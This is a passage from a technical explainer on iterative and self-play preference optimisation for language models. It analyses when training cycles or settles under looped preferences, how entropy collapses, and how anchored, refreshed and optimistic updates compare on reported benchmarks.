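Both models improved a great deal. After three rounds, the small Llama model scored higher than Llama 3.1 70B, which reached 41.4% against GPT-4o on the same test. One round scored 39.0%, slightly better than the 37.0% from three passes of ordinary DPO on a fixed set of comparisons.

It is harder to tell how much the answers improved, because GPT-4o wrote some of the training answers, graded all of them, judged the final test and was one of the two opponents in it. A model might well score higher just by learning to write like GPT-4o. When Tsai and colleagues repeated the training with open models as graders, Llama reached 40.1% and Mistral 16.3%, so most of the gain remained, but GPT-4o still judged the test. The answers also became much longer, especially Mistral's, and nobody has checked whether the length correction works for answers of 7,500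 characters.

In a separate set of runs, Llama rose from 31.7% to 43.9% with GPT-4o's own answers among the candidates, and to 37.0% without them. More than half of the gain therefore depended on a stronger model's answers, which makes the procedure partly imitation. But Llama did catch up with GPT-4o by GPT-4o's own scoring. In round 1, GPT-4o gave its own answers an average of 4.9 and Llama's 3.3. By round 3, Llama's average was about 0.3 points higher than GPT-4o's.

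Each configuration ran only once, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. A three-round run took 35 to 45 hours on four processors and about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o, which helps explain why there were no repeats. The choice between two candidate learning rates also changed win rates by 5 to 10 points. The researchers' own attempt at SPPO ended slightly below the starting model, but they had tuned only its learning rate and draw no conclusion about the method.

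The grading is the most important limit on what these results show about cycling. GPT-4o gave each answer a number, so the grades for any one prompt formed a ranking, which cannot contain a cycle. Tsai and colleagues therefore did not test cyclic preferences, which the method was invented to handle. They also did not evaluate the average policy, for which the convergence proof holds. Their results are good evidence that three rounds of DPO with a strong teacher can improve a model, but not that the method handles cyclic preferences.

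### Why beating the last round is a weak claim

The guarantee that each round's policy beats the previous one also holds in rock, paper, scissors. In the earlier example of a single update with a step size of 1, the formula gives a lower bound of 50.4% on the new policy's win rate against the old one, and the actual rate was 50.8%. But the new policy is easier to exploit. Always playing paper wins 62.5% of the time against the old policy and 63.9% against the new one.

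Beating the previous version guarantees overall progress only when preferences fit a single ranking. Tsai and colleagues state that the guarantee applies only to comparisons with the previous version, under the training judge and on the training prompts, and doesn't ensure higher test scores.

Even without a loop, the training judge may be rewarding the wrong thing. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of SPPO, DPO and identity preference optimisation (IPO) on Mistral 7B, all with PairRM as the training judge. When PairRM compared the resulting models, newer versions beat older ones under all three methods. The results differed when GPT-4 Turbo judged the same models on AlpacaEval, measured by length-controlled win rate.

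| Round | SPPO | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.1% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 1 | 24.8% | 23.8% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 26.9% | 24.2% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 28.5% | 22.3% | 20.1% |

IPO's win rate fell after the first round and DPO's after the second, while their results under PairRM kept improving. When PairRM was the judge, IPO's third version even beat SPPO's. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's bias toward long answers, since IPO's had grown from about 1,700 characters to 2,800. Length can't explain everything, because DPO's final answers were about as long as SPPO's. The DPO model's score on school-level mathematics problems also dropped from 41.9% to 32.3%, and that score doesn't depend on a judge's preferences because each problem has a known answer.

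The models steadily improved by PairRM's ratings but, after a while, got worse at other things. These declines aren't cycling, because in a cycle the training judge would eventually rank an old version above the newest one, and PairRM didn't. A developer who checked only each round's win rate against the previous round would see the same encouraging numbers in either case. Comparing the newest model with much older versions can reveal a cycle, but only a different judge or a test with known answers can reveal that a model has learned to exploit its judge.

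An average win rate can also hide losses on particular kinds of prompt. If a new model wins 60% of comparisons with its predecessor on nine tenths of the prompts and 20% on the rest, its overall win rate is 56%. If the weak tenth were medical questions, for example, the next round would start from a model that had become much worse at them.

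## When does preference training oscillate instead of settling?

Even when the judge's preferences form a loop, a strong enough pull towards a fixed reference can make the policy settle, and drawing some of the compared answers from a fixed source makes settling easier. Chen and colleagues (2026), whose one-round formula appeared in the sky example, worked out how strong the pull must be. They also found that the settings that keep the policy cycling when there is a loop make its answers less varied when there is none.

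### The settings and the update

Their analysis covers one prompt with a fixed list of answers and a judge whose win rates the trainer knows exactly. Three numbers describe the training procedure:

- α is how far the reference policy follows the current model. At 0 the reference never changes, and at 1 the trainer replaces it with the latest model after every round.
- λ is the share of on-policy sampling. The compared answers come from the current model with probability λ, and otherwise from a fixed source π₀, such as an older model.
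- η is the step size, which Chen and colleagues write as β.

Each round of identity preference optimisation then gives

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α · π_ref(y)^(1−α) · exp(η · P(y beats μ_t)), where μ_t = λπ_t + (1−λ)π₀.

With α and λ both equal to 1, this is the multiplicative update that spirals outwards in rock, paper, scissors.

### A loop of three answers

Suppose answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 1/2 + a. Suppose also that the reference and the fixed source both give each answer probability one third. Training then leaves the balanced policy, which also gives each answer probability one third, unchanged, because every answer wins half its comparisons against it. Whether training settles there depends on whether a policy that starts slightly off balance moves back toward it.

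Write the current probabilities as 1/3 + d_A, 1/3 + d_B and 1/3 + d_C, where the three deviations add up to zero. When they are small, the logarithm of A's probability is about log(1/3) + 3d_A, and A's win rate against the sampled answers is 1/2 + aλ(d_B − d_C). Putting both into the update, and dividing by three to turn logarithms back into probabilities, gives

new d_A = α · d_A + (aηλ/3) · (d_B − d_C),

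with matching equations for B and C. The first term shrinks the deviation towards balance. The second pushes it sideways. Treated as an arrow, the three differences (d_B − d_C, d_C − d_A, d_A − d_B) are at right angles to (d_A, d_B, d_C) and √3 times as long. Each round therefore keeps a fraction α of the deviation and adds a sideways step of aηλ/√3 times its length. Chen and colleagues express this as a complex multiplier, α ± i·aηλ/√3. By Pythagoras, the length of the deviation changes by a factor of √(α² + (aηλ)²/3), so the balanced policy is unstable when

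α² + (aηλ)²/3 > 1.

We calculated the table's figures by applying these formulas to a loop in which each answer beats the next 70% of the time, so a is 0.2.

| α | ηλ | Change in deviation per round | Turn per round | Rounds per circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.66% | 6.6° | 55 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −9.3% | 7.3° | 49 |
| 0.9 | 5 | +6.9% | 32.7° | 11 |

When the reference fully follows the model, every loop is unstable, however weak the preferences or small the steps. But a slight pull towards a fixed reference can prevent this instability, because a sideways step makes the deviation only slightly longer. In the first row, any α below 0.993 would make the deviation shrink.

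Weak loops, where win rates are close to 50%, are also much easier to keep stable. With α at 0.9, a loop with 70% win rates becomes unstable once ηλ exceeds 3.8, while a loop with 51% win rates stays stable until ηλ reaches about 75. Many of the near-tie loops found in AI judgments may therefore not cause oscillation at moderate step sizes.

The formula applies only near the balanced policy, so we also ran the exact update numerically for the third row. The spiral stopped growing once each answer's share was swinging between about 5% and 75%, with each cycle taking 13 or 14 rounds. At its most lopsided, the policy lost about 63% of comparisons to the best single answer.

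### How model rounds relate to real ones

Published preference-training runs often last three to six rounds. In the first row of the table, six rounds would turn the policy by about 40 degrees and increase its deviation by 4%. A developer would see the model drift from one style towards another and could easily mistake this for ordinary improvement. Even in the third row, six rounds would turn the policy only a little over half a circle.

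Real training rounds match the formula only loosely. Trainers usually stop a round well before the exact optimum, so the effective step size is smaller than the nominal one. A developer could estimate the effective step size by checking how far a round moves the model. If the reference is the previous model, the log-odds between two answers should shift by η times the difference in their win rates. Suppose one answer wins 60% of its comparisons and another wins 40%, and a round raises the odds of the first against the second by 10%. The effective step size is then log(1.1)/0.2, or about 0.5. The estimate would vary between prompts because one network handles them all.

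Real trainers also blend references differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called TR-DPO, which is available in a widely used training library. At regular intervals it sets

new reference = α · current policy + (1 − α) · old reference.

TR-DPO updates its reference so that the penalty for moving away from it doesn't grow until it blocks further improvement. Its α has a different meaning from the one in Chen and colleagues' formula, where an α of 0.9 keeps a permanent 10% pull towards the original reference. TR-DPO mixes the previous reference into each new one, so the original's weight shrinks with every update. With an α of 0.5, that weight is less than a thousandth after ten updates. The thresholds above therefore can't be applied directly to TR-DPO.

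### When the policy is certain to settle

Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds for any preference function and any starting policy that gives every answer some probability. Let M be the table of margins, P(y beats y') − 1/2, and let ‖M‖ be the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. If

α + (ηλ/2) · ‖M‖ < 1,

then training converges to a single policy. Under this condition, each round brings any two policies closer together, measured by their log-probabilities, so all starting points lead to the same place.

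The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For the 70% loop, ‖M‖ is √3·a, or 0.35. With α at 0.9, the guarantee covers ηλ up to 0.58, but the balanced policy is locally stable up to 3.8. This is partly because the proof adds the two effects as if they pointed in the same direction, when in a loop they are at right angles.

‖M‖ also doesn't distinguish loops from rankings. It is 0.38 in the sky example, where the answers have a clear order, so the condition is stricter there than for the loop. For K answers, Chen and colleagues' general bound on ‖M‖ is (K − 1)/2. With a thousand possible answers and an α of 0.9, a trainer who knew nothing else about the preferences could rely on the guarantee only if ηλ were below 0.0004. The theorem correctly shows which way to adjust each setting, but it doesn't give usable values for a language model.

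Settling also doesn't mean reaching the minimax winner. Setting π_{t+1} equal to π_t in the update shows that a settled policy π* satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( [η/(1 − α)] · P(y beats μ*) ),

where μ* is the corresponding mixture of sampled answers. This has the same form as a single round from the fixed reference with a step size of η/(1 − α). At an α of 0.9 the step size is in effect ten times larger, and at 0.99 a hundred times. A weak anchor can therefore stop a loop and still let the policy move very far from its reference.

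### Entropy collapse when there is a clear ranking

Entropy, −Σ π(y) · log π(y), measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. It is highest when all answers are equally likely and zero when the model always gives the same one. Chen and colleagues study how entropy declines under strongly transitive preferences, meaning that the better answer's win rate never falls as two answers get further apart in the ranking. Chawla and colleagues tested AI judges for this same condition. The preferences in the sky example meet it, as do any that fit the Bradley-Terry model.

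Each round adds η times the gap in win rates to the log-odds of a better answer over a worse one. If α is 1, these gains accumulate without limit, and Chen and colleagues prove that the best answer's probability approaches one while entropy falls to zero. If α is below 1, only a fraction α of the gain carries over to the next round. The total stays finite, and every answer keeps some probability. But the best answer can still take nearly everything. With a balanced reference, its share eventually reaches at least

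1 − 1 / ( exp[ ηλδ / (2(1 − α)) ] − 1 ),

where δ is the smallest gap between neighbouring answers' win rates against the fixed source, multiplied by 1 − λ.

This bound is loose, so solving for the settled policy directly is more informative. The table gives that policy for the sky example with a balanced reference, a step size of 1 and fully on-policy sampling. It also gives the largest ηλ at which the 70% loop is still locally stable. We calculated both columns ourselves.

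| α | Largest stable ηλ for the loop | Final share of the best answer in the sky example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 3.8 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 2.7 | 96% |
| 0.99 | 1.2 | over 99.99% |
| 1 | none | approaches 100% |

With an α of 0.99 and a step size of 1, the loop dies out but the sky example collapses almost completely, so a developer who checked only for cycling would miss the collapse.

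Collapse isn't always a failure, since always answering A is the minimax winner in the sky example. But B still wins a third of its comparisons with A, so if each verdict comes from a different person, a third of those people never get the answer they prefer. A collapsed model also produces no varied answers to compare in the next round, so further training can't reveal that the judge was wrong.

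The effect of λ is less clear. Chen and colleagues list on-policy sampling among the causes of collapse, but their bound contains λ(1 − λ), which falls to zero when sampling is fully on-policy. In the sky example with α at 0.9, switching from balanced off-policy sampling to fully on-policy raises A's final share only from 80% to 81%.

Sampling should matter more when most possible answers are bad. For example, there might be two good answers, one of which beats the other in two comparisons out of three, and 98 bad ones that almost always lose to both. The good answers' win rates then differ by only about 0.013 against an opponent drawn evenly from all 100, but by 0.17 against one drawn from the two good ones. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single round. Having mostly bad answers is probably closer to the situation of a language model, which could write far more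 bad answers than good ones.

Even without self-play, maximising a reward with no KL penalty also leads the policy to always give the highest-reward answer, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls preference collapse. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes adding −log π(y) to each answer's reward, which favours variety. In the sky example, the best policy would then give A 57% of the time, B 29% and C 14%. A would be twice as likely as B, which matches A winning two in three comparisons against B.

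### Loss of variety in trained models

Preference training is only one cause of the variety that language models lose in post-training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared saved stages of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, by measuring how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. In the version trained to reason before answering, fine-tuning on example answers removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO removed another 4%. In the version that answers directly, the figures were 38% and 23%. Some of the loss was desirable. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the loss remained when the researchers counted only correct answers.

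Each of these was a single stage, so the comparison is weak evidence about repeated rounds. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran DPO repeatedly on a small Qwen model that they had first given a trait, such as superstitious optimism. In later rounds, the latest model's answers always counted as winners and the initial model's answers as losers. The trait often grew until it was extreme when each round started from the last checkpoint and used it as the reference, but it mostly stopped growing when each round started again from the initial model.

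This fits the idea that gains accumulate when the reference moves, although the restarts changed the starting weights as well as the reference. Entropy did not change as the formula predicts. As the trait grew, the model's outputs at first became more varied, and variety fell only in runs where the text lost coherence. The formula assumes a fixed list of answers, but a real model can produce new kinds of answers that express the same tendency.

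Researchers have proposed several other mechanisms for entropy collapse in reinforcement learning. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) lists biases from limits on update size, biases from the model's architecture, and a slow build-up of random error. A fall in entropy during a real run is therefore weak evidence for any one explanation.

### A simulation with human ratings

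Chen and colleagues tested their formulas on preferences built from HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which 35,331 answers have separate scores for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took 7,497 prompts with four answers each. For every pair of answers, they picked one of the five criteria at random and used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference in scores into a win rate, so a one-point lead gives a 73% win rate. Of the 7,497 sets of four answers, 118 contained a loop and 4,924 were strongly transitive. They left out the other 2,455.

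These loops come from the researchers' choice to fix one random criterion for each pair, so they don't show that people's preferences are cyclic. If a judge picked a new criterion at every comparison, the win rates would average over the criteria and should form loops less often. Even with fixed criteria, only 1.6% of the sets had a loop. If coin flips had decided all six pairs in each set, 62.5% would have had one, though ties in the scores account for part of the difference.

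The researchers then applied the exact update 3,000 times to each set, starting from equal probabilities and without training a language model. In the cyclic sets, the answers' probabilities varied more over time when α or ηλ was larger, but the amount differed greatly between sets. In the strongly transitive sets, raising either setting drove the final entropy close to zero. When the researchers varied λ separately from η, a larger λ slightly raised the final entropy, contrary to their general account of on-policy sampling.

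In one example, the paper reports lasting oscillation at an α of 0.9 and an ηλ of 0.4, but the linearised update implies that small deviations shrink by at least 9% a round at those values. An ηλ of 4.0 would fit the theory, so the 0.4 is probably a misprint.

They also checked whether errors in the win rates would hide these patterns. For one cyclic and one strongly transitive set, they estimated each win rate from five simulated verdicts and repeated the experiment 50 times. Oscillation and collapse still appeared, although their timing varied. Each estimate stayed fixed for a whole run, whereas real training collects new verdicts, with new errors, each round.

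### What carries over to DPO

DPO has no equally simple formula for the result of a round. Exact training finds a score for each answer such that the Bradley-Terry model reproduces the answer's average win rate against the sampled answers. The update then uses that score in place of the win rate. Near equality, a win rate of 1/2 + m corresponds to a score lead of about 4m, so DPO reacts four times as strongly to a small margin. Chen and colleagues' threshold for the three-answer loop changes accordingly:

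α² + 16(aηλ)²/3 ≥ 1.

With fully on-policy sampling, exact DPO updates at Yuan and colleagues' step size of 10 would make any loop with win rates above about 54% unstable, even with a fixed reference model. Stopping each round early may be why such large swings don't appear in practice.

The guarantee of convergence is much weaker for DPO. It depends on the smallest probability with which the fixed source supplies any answer. With three equally likely answers, half of the sampling on-policy, and an α of 0.9, the guarantee requires ηλ to be below about 0.0007. It doesn't apply when all sampling is on-policy.

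Entropy collapse also occurs under DPO, and can be more severe than under identity preference optimisation. If preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, DPO produces the same scores whatever answers the trainer samples, so changing λ has no effect. In the sky example with a balanced reference, an α of 0.9 and a step size of 1, the odds of A against B settle at 1,024 to 1, compared with about 5 to 1 under identity preference optimisation. In the HelpSteer simulation of DPO, oscillation grew with η and λ but depended little on α, and η had the largest effect on entropy.

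Iterative DPO often uses the settings that these results identify as risky, but poor results don't necessarily mean that the model is cycling. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) ran three rounds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with β = 0.1 and the previous policy as the reference. The model's win rate against its starting point peaked in the second round and fell in the third. They attribute the decline to noisy preferences and over-optimisation. A loop in the training preferences can't explain it, because the reward model that picked the winners gives each answer a single score. The researchers also flipped 10% of the preferences at random, but that doesn't change which answer in a pair is preferred most of the time.

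## Which changes to the algorithm make the latest model settle?

Developers usually release the latest model, but when preferences between answers form a loop, the basic update doesn't pull that model towards the equilibrium. Researchers have added such a pull by keeping the model close to a fixed reference policy in every round, by updating that reference from time to time, and by correcting each step for the direction in which the opponent is moving.

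### A fixed anchor

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD (Nash mirror descent) so that the latest policy converges and the trainer can throw the earlier ones away. Each round first blends the current policy with the reference policy:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ),

where η is the step size and β the strength of the KL penalty. This is a geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of averaging them. The blend then serves as both the opponent and the starting point for the update:

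π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η · P(y beats m_t)).

In the earlier loop, each answer beats the next 70% of the time. With a balanced reference policy, ηβ at 0.1 and a step size of 1, we calculate that each round of Nash-MD shrinks a small deviation from balance by 9.4%. With ηβ still at 0.1, the balanced policy stays stable up to a step size of about 4.2, slightly higher than the 3.8 we found when the current policy was the opponent.

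Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, compare the guarantees of several such methods. For Nash-MD, the latest policy's KL distance from its target after T rounds is at most of the order of

(1−ηβ)^T + η/β.

The first term soon vanishes. The second is a leftover error that shrinks only if the trainer takes smaller steps. With the best step size for a run of T rounds, the sum of the two terms falls roughly as 1/T.

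The target, however, is the equilibrium of a penalised game rather than the minimax winner. Each player's score in this game is its win rate minus β times its divergence from the reference. In the uneven version of rock, paper, scissors, with win rates of 80%, 70% and 60%, the true equilibrium is 33% rock, 17% paper and 50% scissors. With a balanced reference and β at 0.1, we calculate that the penalised equilibrium is 24% rock, 28% paper and 48% scissors. Its exploitability is 0.031, barely below the 0.033 from choosing evenly among the three. Reducing β to 0.01 lowers exploitability to 0.003, but also weakens the pull towards the reference that makes training settle.

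The penalty biases the equilibrium the model converges to. This is a problem if the developer added the penalty only to stop the cycling, but not if the developer also wants it to keep the model's outputs within the range that its judge can assess reliably.

Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), another method from 2024, also uses a fixed anchor but plays against the current policy instead of a blend. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, give the step it tries to follow, which works out as

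π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t)).

This is the anchored update from the discussion of oscillation, with α equal to 1 − ηβ, so the same stability condition applies. In practice, INPO has the advantage of needing only a winner and a loser for each pair of answers, not an estimate of each answer's win rate. Its squared loss sets the same target gap for every pair, and the best fit over many pairs gives each answer credit in proportion to its average win rate. Zhou and colleagues list a convergence rate of about 1/T for the latest policy, but point out that the proof assumes the policy always stays close to the reference, an assumption nobody has verified.

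### Moving the anchor

Refreshing the anchor can remove the bias. In *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) solve a series of penalised games, using each game's solution as the reference policy for the next. They prove that each solution is closer than the last to an equilibrium of the original game, and that the series converges to one. Their procedure is a form of proximal-point method. In the uneven game with β at 0.1, one refresh reduces exploitability from 0.031 to 0.014.

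It may seem odd that a moving reference helps here, when the unanchored update also replaces its reference every round and spirals outwards. The difference is in the opponent. The unanchored update rewards answers for beating the old policy. The solution of a penalised game satisfies

π_new(y) ∝ π_old(y) · exp(P(y beats π_new)/β),

so it rewards answers for beating the new one. Near balance in the 70% loop, an unanchored step with η = 1 multiplies the deviation by 1.0066. Solving the penalised game with β = 1 divides it by 1.0066 instead. With β at 0.1, every refresh removes about 35% of the deviation.

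The new policy appears on both sides of this equation, so the trainer has to find it in a series of smaller steps. Wang and colleagues use magnetic mirror descent, in which the reference acts as a magnet. Each step multiplies the bound on the remaining KL distance by 1/(1 + ηβ), as long as η is small enough relative to β. This fast rate applies within each penalised game, but Zhou and colleagues describe the convergence to the original equilibrium as asymptotic, meaning that it happens eventually, with no stated limit on how long it takes.

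The convergence proof doesn't apply to the version that Wang and colleagues ran on language models. To save memory, they keep a single extra model as both reference and opponent, and replace it with the current policy after a set number of steps. The opponent stays fixed between replacements, so the best policy under the penalty is the result of one unanchored update with a step size of 1/β. Stopping early only makes the step smaller. In an exact loop of three answers, this version would therefore spiral outwards.

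Wang and colleagues used self-play to train Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, to give safer answers. A separate model scored how harmful the answers were (lower is safer). On one set of prompts, the average score fell from 6.37 to −3.76, −8.96 and −11.38 over three rounds. A run with the same number of prompts but no self-play reached only −4.18. The researchers suggest that training against an unchanging opponent overfits the model to that opponent. Keeping the reference model fixed throughout also gave worse results than updating it.

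Neither comparison is evidence about cycles. Refreshing the reference lets the model move further from where it began, which helps whenever the starting model is poor, whether or not there is a loop. Wang and colleagues chose safety for this test because it is a single, well-defined dimension, which makes a ranking more likely than a loop.

They also trained Llama-3-8B for four rounds on 30,000 general prompts and tested every version on six benchmarks.

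| Benchmark | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 41.63 | 41.61 | 42.36 | 42.75 | 42.97 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 48.54 | 50.72 | 50.30 | 51.22 | 51.38 |
| Math Hard | 4.87 | 5.02 | 4.61 | 5.51 | 5.06 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28.95 | 30.12 | 30.29 | 30.12 | 30.54 |
| MUSR (reasoning about long stories) | 42.32 | 42.25 | 41.93 | 40.61 | 40.87 |
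| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.64 | 32.79 | 32.81 | 32.81 | 32.85 |
| Average | 33.16 | 33.75 | 33.72 | 33.84 | 33.95 |

The average rose by 0.8 points, and three quarters of that came in the first round. MUSR fell by about 1.5 points. On a different collection of tests, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, also declined slightly. A drop on one benchmark could come from cycling, but one would also expect it if the preference model gave little weight to the skill being tested. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have had to compare the fourth version with all the earlier ones under the training judge.

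### Looking one step ahead

A third approach needs no anchor. The unanchored update treats the opponent as if it would stay where it is, although the opponent is the same policy and is about to move. An optimistic update assumes instead that win rates will change by as much in the next round as they did in the last:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · [2w_t(y) − w_{t−1}(y)]), where w_t(y) = P(y beats π_t).

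If paper's win rate fell from 60% to 58%, for example, the update uses 56%.

This small change turns the spiral inwards. In the 70% loop with η = 1, write z_t for the deviation from balance as a complex number. As before, the unanchored update multiplies it by 1 + iθ, where θ = aη/√3 = 0.115, and this multiplier has a size of 1.0066. The optimistic update gives

z_{t+1} = z_t + iθ · (2z_t − z_{t−1}).

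If the deviation changes by a constant factor m each round, then m² − (1 + 2iθ)m + iθ = 0. We calculate that the larger solution has size 0.9932 and the smaller has size 0.12, so the smaller one's contribution disappears within a few rounds. An optimistic policy takes about 54 rounds to complete a lap and ends it 31% closer to balance, while an unanchored policy moves 44% further away with each lap.

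The win rates push the policy sideways around the centre of the loop, and the push turns as the policy turns. The change in the push from one round to the next therefore points towards the centre, and the extra term uses that change to correct the policy. The sideways step increases the policy's distance from the centre by about 0.67% a round, but the correction reduces it by about 1.33%, so the policy moves closer to the centre overall.

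An extragradient update gets its forecast by experiment. The trainer takes a trial step, measures win rates against the trial policy, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step with those win rates. EGPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, combines this with a fixed anchor:

π_trial(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t)),

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ) · exp(η · P(y beats π_trial)).

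Each round needs two sets of comparisons, whereas the optimistic update reuses the previous round's comparisons. The table compares the methods in the 70% loop near balance, with a step size of 1. We calculated all the multipliers.

| Update | Deviation multiplied by | Where the latest policy settles |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored | 1.0066 | Nowhere |
| INPO's exact step, ηβ = 0.1 | 0.907 | Penalised equilibrium |
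| Nash-MD, ηβ = 0.1 | 0.906 | Penalised equilibrium |
| Refreshed anchor, each game solved exactly, β = 1 | 0.9934 | Original equilibrium |
| Extragradient without an anchor | 0.9934 | Original equilibrium |
| Optimistic | 0.9932 | Original equilibrium |

Looking ahead alone reverses the spiral, but slowly at this step size. The optimistic policy takes about 100 rounds to halve its deviation, while an anchor with a 10% pull takes about seven.

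With the anchor, EGPO's latest policy approaches the penalised equilibrium at a rate of (1−ηβ)^T. With a small β, it can come within ε of the original equilibrium in roughly 1/ε rounds, compared with about 1/ε² for the average policy of SPO or SPPO. Zhou and colleagues also allow for errors in the estimated win rates. Noise with variance σ² doesn't slow EGPO down, but it leaves a permanent error of order σ²/(ηβ²). Halving β at the same step size therefore quadruples this error, so a weaker penalty brings the target closer to the original equilibrium but makes training more sensitive to noise in the win rates.

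Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, study the optimistic update with no anchor at all. They prove that after an initial period, which may include oscillation, the latest policy's KL distance from an equilibrium falls by at least a constant factor per round. Mathematicians call this linear convergence. The theorem has these conditions:

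- The game must have an equilibrium that gives every answer some probability, though it may have other equilibria too.
- The step size times the largest margin in the preference function must be below 1/2. Margins never exceed 1/2, so any step size below 1 is safe.
- The trainer must know every win rate exactly and be able to set each answer's probability separately.

The largest margin in the 70% loop is 0.2, so the theorem covers step sizes below 2.5. Our linearised calculation gives an actual limit of 5 near balance.

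### From a list of answers to a language model

The condition about equilibria is more restrictive than it sounds. It rules out the sky example, where the equilibrium is to answer A every time. A single nonsensical answer that loses to everything else also violates the condition, because no equilibrium includes that answer, and a language model can write countless nonsensical answers. An older result (Wei et al., 2020) instead requires a unique equilibrium, but its bounds can be exponentially worse.

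Even where the theorem applies, its rate depends on the cube of ε, the smallest probability that the equilibrium assigns to any answer. If the equilibrium covers a million answers, ε is at most one in a million and its cube at most 10⁻¹⁸. Chen and colleagues (2025) expect the true rate to be better than their bound. They also cite a proof that under this update and many related ones, the latest policy can converge arbitrarily slowly, even in games with two options per player, so no single rate can hold for every game.

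Several of these methods define each new policy as the exact solution of a training problem, but the trainer can only approximate that solution with a limited number of gradient steps, and the errors can build up from round to round. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by using a single gradient step on a version of the IPO loss, with freshly sampled answers. They show that this step reproduces each half of the EGPO update if every answer has its own adjustable parameter. A neural network shares its parameters among all answers, so in practice the match is only approximate.

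Chen and colleagues compared these methods in simulated games. Some games had 10 possible answers with separately adjustable probabilities, and others had 100 answers and used a small neural network. With 10 answers, the optimistic method converged linearly in every game, while the anchored methods stalled at an error set by their penalty. SPPO, Magnetic Preference Optimization and a third method that solves a training problem in every round did not converge with ten gradient steps per round, even after an extensive search for good settings. More steps might have helped, but these methods already took three to ten times as long to run. The optimistic method also did best with the neural network. The researchers lacked the computing resources to test it on a language model.

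A trainer also needs to find the answers that beat the current policy. Nan and colleagues construct a case in which INPO makes no real progress until it has drawn a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/β. The reference policy almost never produces the critical answer, so the model gets no training signal that this answer beats its own. At β = 0.0025, the value used in their experiments, the number of samples in the theorem is on the order of 10⁴³. This is a worst case rather than a forecast, but it shows that a model can look settled only because training hasn't included the answer that would change it.

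A policy can also settle on the equilibrium of a slightly wrong preference function. In *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note that when one answer is only slightly preferred to another, a small error in the estimated preferences can reverse their order. They train against the worst preference function within a set distance of the estimated one. Outside AI judges preferred the resulting summaries to Nash-MD's in five of six set-ups. But the convergence proof for their method covers only the average policy, not the latest one, whose convergence Nash-MD was invented to guarantee.

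### What comparisons of trained models find

Nan and colleagues ran INPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds of 20,000 prompts, and repeated every configuration three times. They compared INPO with their own method, DENPO, which adds a term that keeps the model close to its recent answers and searches for opponents that expose poorly explored answers. The table gives average scores after the third round. GPT-4 Turbo judges the AlpacaEval answers, and those scores are corrected for length. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of ten.

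| Model | AlpacaEval | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 28.6% | 6.64 | 36.4% |
| INPO, usual step size | 45.8% | 6.99 | 50.8% |
| INPO, eight times larger | 26.8% | 5.38 | 17.7% |
| DENPO, usual step size | 44.3% | 6.93 | 50.7% |
| DENPO, eight times larger | 47.9% | 7.04 | 55.1% |

With the largest step size, INPO ended below the starting model on every measure in all three runs because the step was too large for stable training. In theory, large steps can also make a policy spiral outwards when preferences form a loop, but the preference feedback here couldn't produce one because it came from a reward model that gives each answer a single score. DENPO's better results at that setting are therefore evidence that it trains more stably, not that it protects against cycles. At the usual step size, it scored slightly below INPO.

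These step sizes are also far outside the range where exact updates would be stable in a loop. INPO's usual setting corresponds to η = 133 and ηβ = 0.33. By the earlier stability condition, exact updates at that setting would be unstable in any three-answer loop with win rates above about 51%. Real rounds stop far short of the exact update, so how well the anchor prevents cycling depends on the effective step size, which the researchers did not measure.

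In language-model tests that gave each method the same number of passes over the data, Zhou and colleagues found that EGPO beat the methods they compared it with in head-to-head win rates. This suggests that the single-step version works on real models. But neither a higher win rate nor a better benchmark score shows that a method avoided a cycle. Showing that would require a judge whose preferences contain a known loop, an unanchored run that cycles through it, and a second run that differs only in the anchor or the forecast.

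### Changing the game or the goal

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) avoids the moving opponent by changing the order of play. It trains a leader, which answers first, and a follower, which is given that answer and trained to produce a better one. Randomising doesn't help the leader, because the follower always responds to the leader's actual answer. Without a penalty, the leader does best by always giving the answer that loses by the least to its strongest rival.

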